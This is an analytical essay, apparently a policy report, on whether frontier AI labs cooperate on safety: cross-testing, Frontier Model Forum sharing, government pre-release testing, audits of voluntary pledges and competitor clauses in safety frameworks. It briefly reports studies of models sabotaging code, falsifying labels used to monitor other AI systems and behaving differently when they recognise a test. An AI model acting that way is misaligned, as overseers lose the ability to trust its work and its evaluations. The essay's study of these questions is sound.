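On August 1, 2025, after the testing period but before the reports appeared, Anthropic announced that it had revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API. It had learned that OpenAI engineers were using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, ahead of the launch of GPT-5. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic's spokesperson, Christopher Nulty, called this "a direct violation of our terms of service". The terms forbid customers from reverse engineering the models or using them to develop competing products, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*.

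OpenAI did not deny testing Claude. Its chief communications officer, Hannah Wong, said companies routinely evaluate other AI systems to measure progress and improve safety. She called Anthropic's decision to revoke its access disappointing because Anthropic still had access to OpenAI's API. Nulty also described such testing as standard practice, and said Anthropic would continue to give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation* quotes both statements from *WIRED*.

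Both companies still published their cross-test findings later in the month that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, and Anthropic's promise of continued access for safety tests suggests it did not want to end cooperation on safety. But that exception is hard to apply, because Anthropic cannot tell from a request alone what OpenAI will do with the answer. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding and creative writing, which looks like product research, and on requests involving child sexual abuse material, self-harm and defamation, which looks like safety testing. As long as one company's commercial terms govern the other's access, a dispute about products can interrupt safety work even if neither side intends it to.

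### No published second round

No public record shows that OpenAI and Anthropic, or any other pair of frontier labs, completed a cross-test in 2026. Earlier that year, the two companies and their lawyers did work on a legally binding agreement to search each other's models for vulnerabilities and possible dangers, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese news item that relays reporting by The Information. Under the proposed agreement, each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data.

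Accounts of what happened next differ. The Chinese headline describes the companies as still in talks, while The Information's describes them as nearing a deal. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, Ehsan (2026) writes that the companies quietly dropped the plan after it had reached the contracts stage, and argues that no voluntary safety agreement can escape the same trap. One failed negotiation is not enough to support that conclusion, especially since the same two companies had completed a similar exercise a year earlier. The plan may also have been revived since. The Information reported in September that OpenAI was rethinking its safety strategies in response to fears among its employees and others, and presented mutual testing as one option.

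Labs continued to test competitors' models on their own. The index of Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* up to July 2026 lists the 2025 exercise and no second one, but it includes several studies of other companies' models. In October 2025, Anthropic published a comparison of how models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and itself handled more than 300,000 questions that forced a choice between values. In July 2026, it described models from several developers sabotaging code, assisting fraud and falsifying the labels used to monitor other AI systems. Such studies can expose a rival's failures to the public, but they do not require labs to trust each other or exchange anything, and the rival need not relax any safeguards or respond to the findings. Anthropic also acknowledges that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and that choosing cases where the model did not say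 it recognised one is far from enough to rule this out.

### Information sharing through the Frontier Model Forum

Cross-tests remain rare, but six companies have a standing arrangement for exchanging safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta have since joined. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, told a US House subcommittee in June 2026 that all six members were party to its information-sharing agreement (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Musk's SpaceXAI is not a member, and neither is any Chinese lab.

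The members signed the agreement in March 2025, after a year of work by their experts and lawyers. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three kinds of information that it covers:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model or its safeguards. A member might report a new jailbreak, or a way to corrupt the data on which a model trains.
- Threats are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it. Reports may identify the attackers and how they work.
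- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting without human control.

Safety reports differ greatly in what they reveal about the lab that shares them. A report of an outside attack reveals little about the lab's research. A jailbreak report reveals a weakness, though attackers may already know about it. A report of a dangerous new capability shows competitors how advanced the lab's latest model is, perhaps before its release. Capability reports would do the most to shorten the deployment lag, but labs also have the strongest commercial reason to withhold them.

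The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, states that members had shared information of the kinds the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It says members had also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test data on biology and cybersecurity questions that have both legitimate and dangerous uses. These examples fit the idea that labs share what they lose least by sharing, but they are weak evidence for it, because the update is short and the Forum would have good reason not to publicise a warning about a dangerous capability.

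In the clearest reported case, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used the Forum to share information about Chinese competitors extracting their models' outputs, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), which relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. The method, called adversarial distillation, trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. Meserole told Congress that it transfers the stronger model's abilities without its safeguards, so there is a safety argument for stopping it. But it also lets a competitor obtain cheaply what the American companies spent heavily to develop, so the labs would have had reason to cooperate even if they cared nothing about safety.

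The Forum has not published the full agreement, how many reports each member has made, how quickly, or whether a report has ever led another lab to change or delay a model. A contributor to *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, an online discussion, pointed out that outsiders therefore cannot tell whether or how the agreement will be enforced. The contributor also saw a benefit in privacy, since a company's lawyers and press officers might let researchers send rivals a finding they would never approve for publication.

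Confidentiality makes sharing easier, but it also makes free riding harder to detect, at least from outside. Members might notice if one of them never submitted a report, and in a group of six that could embarrass it. But sharing is voluntary, and the Forum has published nothing that mentions a penalty for not sharing. In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) itself argued that companies needed clearer protections and incentives to share responsibly. Meserole asked for guidance on what companies may exchange under antitrust and export-control law, and on when information they volunteer to the government could become public.

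The Forum also planned to try sharing information with nonmember companies, starting with other frontier labs. This could help especially with jailbreaks that work on many companies' models, since attackers can turn to a lab that never received the warning. But wider sharing also makes leaks more likely and brings in companies that members have less experience working with.

### Testing by the US and British governments

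A government institute does not sell a competing model, so labs can show it systems that they would not show each other. Late in 2024, OpenAI gave the US and UK AI Safety Institutes access to its o1 model before release. (The American body is now CAISI, and the British one is the AI Security Institute.) They ran separate but complementary tests of its abilities in cybersecurity, biology and software development, using earlier OpenAI models and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for comparison. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* gives these results:

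| Test | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges (US) | 45% | 35% |
| Cybersecurity tasks at "apprentice" level (UK) | 36% | 46% |
| Improving a machine-learning model (US) | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 57% | 58% |

o1 performed about as well as the best comparison models on the biology questions, and better when it could use specialised software. The British institute did not publish its own biology results. The institutes concluded that o1 was mostly on a par with models already available but somewhat better at cryptography, where it solved three challenges that no other model had.

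The two cybersecurity tests ranked o1 differently. In the American test, o1 led by four challenges out of 40, and NIST warns that small differences may fall within the margin of error. The tested version also had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers. Testers worked around these faults, but a version that handled tools better might have scored higher on many tests. In general, getting a model earlier before release gives testers more time to find problems, but the model may be less like the one customers will use.

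NIST says only that the tests ran for "a limited period" and calls the findings preliminary, because more time and resources could have widened them. The institutes gave OpenAI their findings before it released o1 on December 5, 2024, and the public overview followed on December 18. OpenAI could therefore have acted on a worrying result, but NIST mentions no score that would have required it to. The institutes found no alarming jump in ability, so this case doesn't show what OpenAI would have done about one.

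CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI provide for tests before and after release. MeriTalk reported that CAISI has also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In June, a presidential order created a 30-day window before release in which national security agencies can examine the models most capable of cyberattacks. Participation is voluntary, and the government cannot approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

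The White House completed its framework for these reviews in August without disclosing what measures testers would use or when companies would start, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). This secrecy could affect competition. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the big companies had read the framework, while the government largely left out developers of open-source models. A company that knows what testers will look for can prepare its model and launch schedule accordingly.

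In Britain, access has been less steady. The AI Security Institute tested an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5 as part of its continuing work with Anthropic, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute looked for signs that the model would misbehave given the opportunity, which is harder to test than whether it can do a task. In the spring of 2026 the institute also evaluated the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The reports that both companies would withhold new models from it came in September. Kelly noted that this was Anthropic's second refusal in a month.

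| Arrangement | Who gets access | When, and for how long | Can a result delay release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of o1, 2024 | US and UK institutes | Before release, for a "limited period" | Only if OpenAI chose to wait |
| CAISI agreements | CAISI | Before and after release; no set length announced | No power to delay announced |
| June 2026 order | US national security agencies | A 30-day window before release | No government power to block |
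| British testing | AI Security Institute | Before release for some models | The company can decline the test itself |

A fixed window could still help testers. Some of those who spoke to Axios had only days with a model, so 30 days would be a considerable improvement if labs granted the full period. If all the leading labs took part, each would give up the same amount of time, so skipping the test would bring less of an advantage. But a lab that fears a competitor will launch first can shorten the window or ignore it.

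### Do labs cooperate only where it is cheap?

These cases suggest that labs cooperate on safety when it does them little commercial harm. A fair test of this explanation would judge the harm by features that anyone could have checked in advance, because inferring it from the labs' agreement would make the explanation true by definition. The harm should be greater if cooperation involves an unreleased model, if a competitor receives the information or access, or if a bad result can delay a launch.

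| Case | Unreleased model? | Goes to a competitor? | Result can force a delay? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 cross-test | No | Yes | No | Completed |
| OpenAI–Anthropic proposal, 2026 | No | Yes | None reported | No public sign of completion |
| Frontier Model Forum | Not public | Yes | None reported | Continuing |
| US and UK test of o1 | Yes | No | No | Completed |
| UK tests of later models | Some | No | No | Granted for some models, reportedly refused for others |

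Labs have given competitors access to released models and governments access to unreleased ones, but no lab is publicly known to have let a competitor test an unreleased model. None of these arrangements lets an outsider stop a launch. This pattern supports the explanation that labs avoid forms of coordination that would hurt them commercially, but there are too few cases to rule out other explanations. For instance, labs may keep unreleased models from rivals because a leak would be dangerous, and governments may not have asked for the power to stop a launch.

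Some cooperation did put the labs' reputations at risk. The cross-test let each company publish its competitor's failures, and Anthropic's findings included ChatGPT models giving dangerous instructions. OpenAI linked to that report from its own. The findings did less damage because OpenAI had already moved on to GPT-5, but a company concerned only with its image would hardly have invited a rival to look for such faults. Anthropic also published results in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed Anthropic's own best model in the test. Labs have given outside evaluators more access than they have given each other, including letting METR test their most capable internal models.

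Anthropic's six-week delay in November 2026 is a stronger counterexample to the view that labs never give up revenue for safety. Johnson reported that the company delayed to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. The company also benefited, since customers may trust it more and a serious hacking incident could have cost it far more than six weeks of sales. But it accepted a definite delay to reduce a possible harm, and no competitor had promised to wait too. Because this was one lab's decision about its own model, it does not show whether labs would agree to bind themselves to similar sacrifices.

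Companies may also fail to cooperate when the risk is low. The 2026 proposal would have exposed only models already on sale, and each side would have promised not to keep the other's data, yet a year after their first exercise the companies had not publicly completed a second. They also reportedly refused the British institute access to new models after giving it access to earlier ones. The commercial stakes may have risen as models became more capable. Lawyers may also have slowed the proposal, the API dispute may have left some distrust, and the companies may have preferred to work with the US government. Public accounts do not establish which of these mattered.

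## Whether companies kept their earlier safety promises

AI labs have made many public promises about safety, which outsiders can compare with what followed. In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including promises to test their models for dangers, share information about risks and protect model weights, the files that hold a trained model, from theft. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The White House set no penalty for breaking the commitments and created no way to monitor them.

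### The audit of the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. A company earned a point for a question if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers separately scored each company on each question. They agreed in 76% of cases and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

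The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). These six are the members of the Frontier Model Forum. The other ten companies averaged 41%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Small gaps mean little, since OpenAI's lead over Anthropic comes from a single question.

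Results varied more between promises than between companies:

| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 of 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 of 16 |
| Report uses for which their models are unsuitable | 15 of 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Join a forum that shares information about risks | 7 of 16 |
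| Share nonpublic information with the government | 2 of 16 |
| Test for every risk on the White House's list | 2 of 16 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 of 16 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 of 16 |

Companies did best where keeping the promise was easy or helped sales. Wang and colleagues point out that a company that wants customers will describe what its model can do anyway. All 16 companies met the promise to join a forum because they all belonged to a consortium of the US AI Safety Institute. The average score for marking AI-generated sound and images was 92%, but half of the companies made no such models and passed automatically. The other eight averaged 84%.

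The commitment to protect model weights had the lowest average score, 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it. (Wang and colleagues also give a figure of 22.9%, but only 17% fits their scores for individual companies.) A zero means that the researchers found no public proof that a company protected its weights, though it may still have done so. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company may keep quiet about its security to avoid helping thieves, and it may not be allowed to reveal what it has told a government. Still, for each point on weight security, at least one company published enough to earn it, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

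The scores can also overstate how well companies kept their promises. Wang and colleagues relied entirely on the companies' own documents, and they gave credit for a constructive step even when a company's other conduct worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children for working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The audit also has no earlier baseline, so it cannot show whether a company acted because of its promise or would have done so anyway.

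The companies competing hardest at the frontier scored highest in the audit, the opposite of what a simple race to the bottom would predict. But the White House had aimed the commitments at makers of the most powerful models, and several of the lower-scoring companies mostly use models that others develop. The frontier companies also had more specialists to do the work and write it up. The result is better evidence that competition does not stop labs from meeting easy or visible commitments than that competition makes them careful.

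### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies made the next round of promises in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They agreed to halt models that presented extreme risks and to publish safety frameworks before a summit in Paris in February 2025. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but said that governments would eventually have to back them with formal regulation, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

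Many companies were late. In September 2024, only four had published frameworks, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). Just after the deadline, a watchdog group called The Midas Project found that most of the sixteen, including Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral, had not fully kept the promise, as reported in Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). A company could fail that test because its framework lacked a single element. But ten months later, at least eight signatories still had no framework, since METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twenty companies that had joined the commitments by December 2025 and twelve published frameworks.

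The frameworks that did appear were often thin. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a young field, because the older industries have had decades to develop their methods.

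In METR's comparison of twelve companies' frameworks, all twelve described safeguards for deployed models and some form of accountability. All also reserved the right to change their policies and described how they would do so. Only nine gave conditions for stopping a release. Eight gave conditions for stopping development, while the other four named no circumstances in which they would stop building a model. Only seven planned tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities.

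### The 2026 scorecard

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) is the newest independent scorecard. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI and other technologies. It gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, using public documents and a survey that five of them answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, with no fixed weights for the 37 indicators. The overall grade is the average of the six area grades on the American scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

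| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C− |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The index covers much more than kept promises. Companies get credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be controlled. A company that disagrees with the statement can therefore lose marks without breaking a promise. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several panel members are known for their concern about advanced AI. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies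 that publish their model weights, because their customers can add the safety controls they need.

The index also gives only limited support to the earlier framework scores. The institute took its framework indicators from SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues work, and used some of SaferAI's evidence. The institute's own panel decided the grades, but two scorecards built on the same criteria tend to give similar results.

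The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or cancelled promises to pause on their own if their models approached specified dangers, and that some now make restraint depend on what competitors do. For three of the four labs, readers can check this against published frameworks without relying on the panel's judgment.

### How three labs wrote their rivals into their frameworks

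Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It required the company to have matching safeguards if a model reached a certain level of ability. PC Gamer quotes the original text, in which Anthropic accepted that it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. In October 2024 the company restated its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, a promise that applied regardless of what other developers did.

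Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, ended that arrangement. The company now separates the measures it will take regardless of its competitors from a more demanding list that it recommends for the whole industry. It writes of these recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

The difference between what Anthropic promises and what it recommends for the industry is largest for AI that could automate AI research. Anthropic promises to keep records of all its critical development work, search for new security methods and publish risk reports that outsiders review. Its much stricter recommendation is that a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even the most powerful states could not steal the model to cause a catastrophe, and that no insider, including the chief executive, could misuse it to cause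 one.

An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations defined by its competitors' position:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model and clearly no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is under control. This duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will delay until it at least matches their level of safety.
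- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will try to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

These promises do not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic has no duty to wait in that situation, which is the most dangerous one in the formal models. The company also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Version 3.4, from July 2026, still had an appendix on competitors.

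OpenAI had added an adjustment clause ten months before Anthropic's revision. If another developer releases a model with dangerous abilities and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". To do so, OpenAI must confirm that such a release has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause immediately drew criticism.

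The last condition limits how far the clause could drive a race to the bottom. If two labs followed it faithfully, neither could lower its safeguards first, because each may only respond to a rival that has already released something less safe. But a third lab without such a rule could release a less safe model, and every lab with the clause could then lower its safeguards to just above that lab's. The condition on overall risk offers less protection than it seems to, because when several weakly protected models are already available, each further one adds little danger by comparison. A series of labs could each satisfy the condition while the total risk kept rising.

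Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, lets the company consider competitors' models when deciding whether it is acceptable to release a model that could help people cause severe harm. The company may take into account what similar public models can do and how well their makers protect them. It reasons that if those models are as capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. The framework also recommends very strong security for AI that could fully automate the company's research teams, but stresses that the whole field must adopt it.

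| | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (February 2026) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What competitors' conduct can change | The safeguards OpenAI requires in one area of risk | Whether Anthropic has a duty to delay | Whether remaining risk counts as acceptable |
| When it matters | A rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Anthropic is clearly ahead, or all close rivals are careful | Similar public models have weaker safeguards |
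| Main limit | OpenAI must announce the change and stay safer than the rival | Some safeguards stay whatever rivals do | An internal body must approve the risk |

OpenAI starts with a strict rule and lists exceptions, while Anthropic starts without a duty to pause and lists the cases in which it accepts one. OpenAI therefore needs evidence that a rival has been careless before it can relax its safeguards, whereas Anthropic has to wait only if there is evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind. Labs can see little of one another's work, and this uncertainty makes OpenAI more likely to keep its safeguards and Anthropic more likely to go ahead.

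OpenAI also retains a promise similar to Anthropic's old one, to stop further development of any model that reaches its "Critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards. But company leaders can reject the advice of the internal safety group that assesses models. The Future of Life Institute recommends removing this power.

### Whether competition caused the retreat

Anthropic gave competition as a reason for its change. Its new policy describes a "collective action problem", in which the danger depends on several developers and no single one can control it. Anthropic argues that if a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In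 a statement to *Business Insider*, quoted by Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of regulation.

Anthropic also admits in the policy that the feared situation "has not yet arisen". It changed its promise because of what it expected competitors to do, before any of them had taken advantage of a pause. This is close to the mechanism in the race-to-the-bottom argument. The revision therefore provides no evidence of how much Anthropic would have lost by pausing.

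Competition was not the only reason. In its announcement of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) gave three:

1. Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which meant the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But a long laboratory study did not settle whether the risk was high, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.
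2. The US government had shown little interest in safety regulation.
3. One company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

The first and third would trouble even a lab with no rivals. But a monopolist could wait until the science improved, while Anthropic found waiting unattractive because others would not wait. Competition is therefore a documented part of the cause, but the evidence cannot show whether the old pledge would have survived without it. Companies also have reason to blame their rivals for an unpopular decision, since otherwise they would have to admit that they wanted to keep growing.

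People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it did. Anthropic changed the policy openly and says it did so before its models reached the higher levels, for which it had never fully defined the safeguards. On that reading, it withdrew the promise before it had to act on it. The distinction matters little to a competitor, because in the games described earlier, a pledge makes a rival more willing to hold back only if the rival believes the pledge will still apply when it becomes hard to keep.

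OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's safety policies both allow competitors' conduct to affect how much protection the company requires. The policies are not evidence that either company has used these clauses, or that a competitor caused either one to weaken a particular safeguard. Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision also made some rules stricter. The company began tracking risks at lower levels of model ability and raised the security standard for models that people could misuse, according to the review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, though the framework still relies on the company's own judgment with little outside accountability.

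Some retreats from earlier promises have explanations unrelated to rivals. In October 2024, Anthropic moved from full assessments every three months to assessments every six months or after a fourfold increase in effective computing power. It said the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough work. In the same revision, it stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards, because it had concluded that this ability was less dangerous at the level first chosen than it had thought. Such explanations may be convenient, but a careful lab might also lengthen an interval to improve its tests.

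### Shorter tests and late documents

The evidence about testing times is weaker, because it consists mostly of a trend and a suspicion that competition caused it. In April 2025, The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4 two years earlier. Outside testers later gave Axios a similar account, saying they got days instead of weeks. Over those two years, however, the number of releases and the methods of testing changed along with competition, so the effect of competition is hard to isolate.

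OpenAI gave another explanation in its framework of the same month. It wrote that it could now release better models more often because new reasoning methods added abilities with less training than before. It therefore needed automated tests that it could run on every model, and occasional, slower expert studies to check those tests. If the automated tests are good, a review can take less time and still find as much. Competition may be one reason for the faster releases, but OpenAI attributed them to technical progress.

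Dates alone could easily mislead, because the leading labs release models so often that almost any shortened test will fall close to some rival's launch. Internal messages or testimony showing that managers cut a test to launch before a competitor would be more convincing. So would a record of many releases showing that the same lab tests for less time when a rival is about to launch, after allowing for how much each model had changed. Without either kind of evidence, the reports show that testing became shorter but not why.

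The missed Seoul deadline is a clearer case of late safety documentation, but competition explains it poorly. Meta and xAI faced the same rivals as OpenAI and Anthropic, which already had frameworks. Shared competitive pressure cannot explain that difference, or why grades in the 2026 index range from C+ to F across nine companies in the same market. It may explain why several of them loosened their promises in the same period.

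Anthropic's rules now allow some delay in reporting risks. It publishes risk reports every three to six months instead of with each new model, and it has 30 days to publish a discussion of significant new risks it finds in a model it is using internally. The Future of Life Institute urges OpenAI to assess the risks of wide internal use before that use begins, not afterwards. Periodic reporting and late assessment can both be explained without a rival's launch, but both lengthen the deployment lag that makes cheating on a joint slowdown more tempting in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

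### The race to the top

Anthropic's founders also expected competition to encourage safer practices. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is workable and market pressure leads others to copy it. He distinguishes this from building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI.

According to Amodei, the main pressure comes from hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of a particular responsible practice. When such a candidate accepts, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was the reason. After a few candidates have done this, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

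This mechanism changes how much a lab gains by being careful, which trust between labs cannot do. In the first worked example above, a lab gained 3 by skipping a test, whatever its rival did. If skipping the test also made it lose staff worth more than 3, even a lab that distrusted everyone would do better to test. Skilled AI researchers are scarce enough for this to be plausible. The effect should be strongest for practices that job candidates can see and care about, such as published policies and research, and weaker for those they can't see from outside, such as how thoroughly a lab protects its weights or how long it tests a model that only its staff use.

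Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, since he also uses it to justify founding a company at the frontier. He does not name the practices that spread, so outsiders cannot check his claim against dates. The candidates are also a selected group, and he has prompted them to give the reason they pass on. He acknowledges that the race to the bottom is "very real" and that his strategy contains a tension, because a company does more to raise other companies' standards when it leads, but leading also speeds up the field.

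### How safety frameworks spread

The history of safety frameworks is the best test of his theory because the documents are dated. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted it that September. Anthropic writes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". Google DeepMind dates its first version to May 17, 2024, eight months after Anthropic's and four days before the Seoul commitments. The summit may have influenced the timing at least as much as Anthropic's example did.

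After Seoul the two influences are hard to separate, because governments had asked for the frameworks and companies had promised them by a deadline. Most of the twelve frameworks that METR counted appeared after that request. US states and the European Union then began to require them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the frameworks as a foundation for laws in California and New York and for the EU's AI Act. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May explaining how its practices fit the California law and the EU code of practice. A race to the top may have started the process, but a company that publishes a framework today may be doing so only because the law requires it.

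Some labs do acknowledge drawing on each other's frameworks. In footnotes to its 2025 framework, OpenAI notes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's revised policy, and that Meta's framework influenced its criteria for deciding which risks to track. Google DeepMind cites frameworks from Anthropic and OpenAI as part of the discussion that informed its own. These acknowledgements are stronger evidence of copying than the order in which the frameworks were published. They also show that Anthropic was not the only source of ideas for other labs.

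Labs can also copy one another in weakening their commitments. OpenAI's clause on careless rivals came first, Anthropic's revision followed in February 2026, and in April Google DeepMind published a version that considers rivals' safeguards. No one has shown that one text inspired the next, and the companies may have reached the same idea separately. But competition for staff pushes labs toward stricter practices only while a leading lab is stricter than the rest. Once the most safety-minded company says it cannot keep a promise alone, its competitors have less to lose by dropping theirs.

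### Models that labs held back

The most prominent case of a lab limiting a model's release is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic found that Mythos could discover and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance. According to the Future of Life Institute, the model found thousands of these flaws, in nearly every major operating system and web browser, and some runs cost less than $50. In June, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a successor with added safeguards.

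Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Fable 5, citing national security, and similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol. The institute's account therefore does not show that OpenAI held back because Anthropic had. The government may have restrained both companies because it was alarmed about hacking. Crediting the race to the top would require knowing what OpenAI's release plans for Sol were before any official became involved.

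Anthropic still gave up sales by choosing not to widely release a model that customers would have wanted. Caution was also in the company's own interest, as it was with the six-week delay in November 2026. Limiting access to a model because it is too dangerous advertises how powerful it is. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei writes that Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its lead at many points. The six-week delay is another example, and it came after the company had dropped its general promise to pause. A lab with no duty to wait may still wait when the danger is specific and near.

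Anthropic also gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model, because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Yet the institute found that over the two years to 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses and sought defence partnerships.

Mythos may have influenced what rivals said about policy more than how they released models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei treats the model as proof that AI now matters to national security and welcomes other companies' move towards positions Anthropic had long supported. By July, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, much as Hassabis of Google DeepMind had in January. But each would act only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped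 at the same time under terms everyone could verify. The companies did not say what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. None promised to stop first, so these statements do not replace the unilateral pledges the same companies had weakened.

### Real copying and imitation on paper

A company can copy a rival's safety framework in a few weeks without changing how it builds models. One way to check whether a framework affects practice is to see whether it ties bad test results to decisions. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI had thresholds but no procedure linking them to whether it released a model. The institute also could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives. Both frameworks had the usual sections, but a reader would not know from them what would happen when a model failed a test.

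The clearest candidate for a safeguard that other companies really copied is Anthropic's use of classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests and answers, to block help with biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic introduced the safeguard in May 2025 and says that some other companies have since installed similar classifiers for biological weapons. These classifiers take computing power and sometimes refuse harmless requests, so a company has little reason to run them for show. Outsiders can also test them by trying to get forbidden answers from each lab's models, which they cannot do with a promise about how a company will treat some future system.

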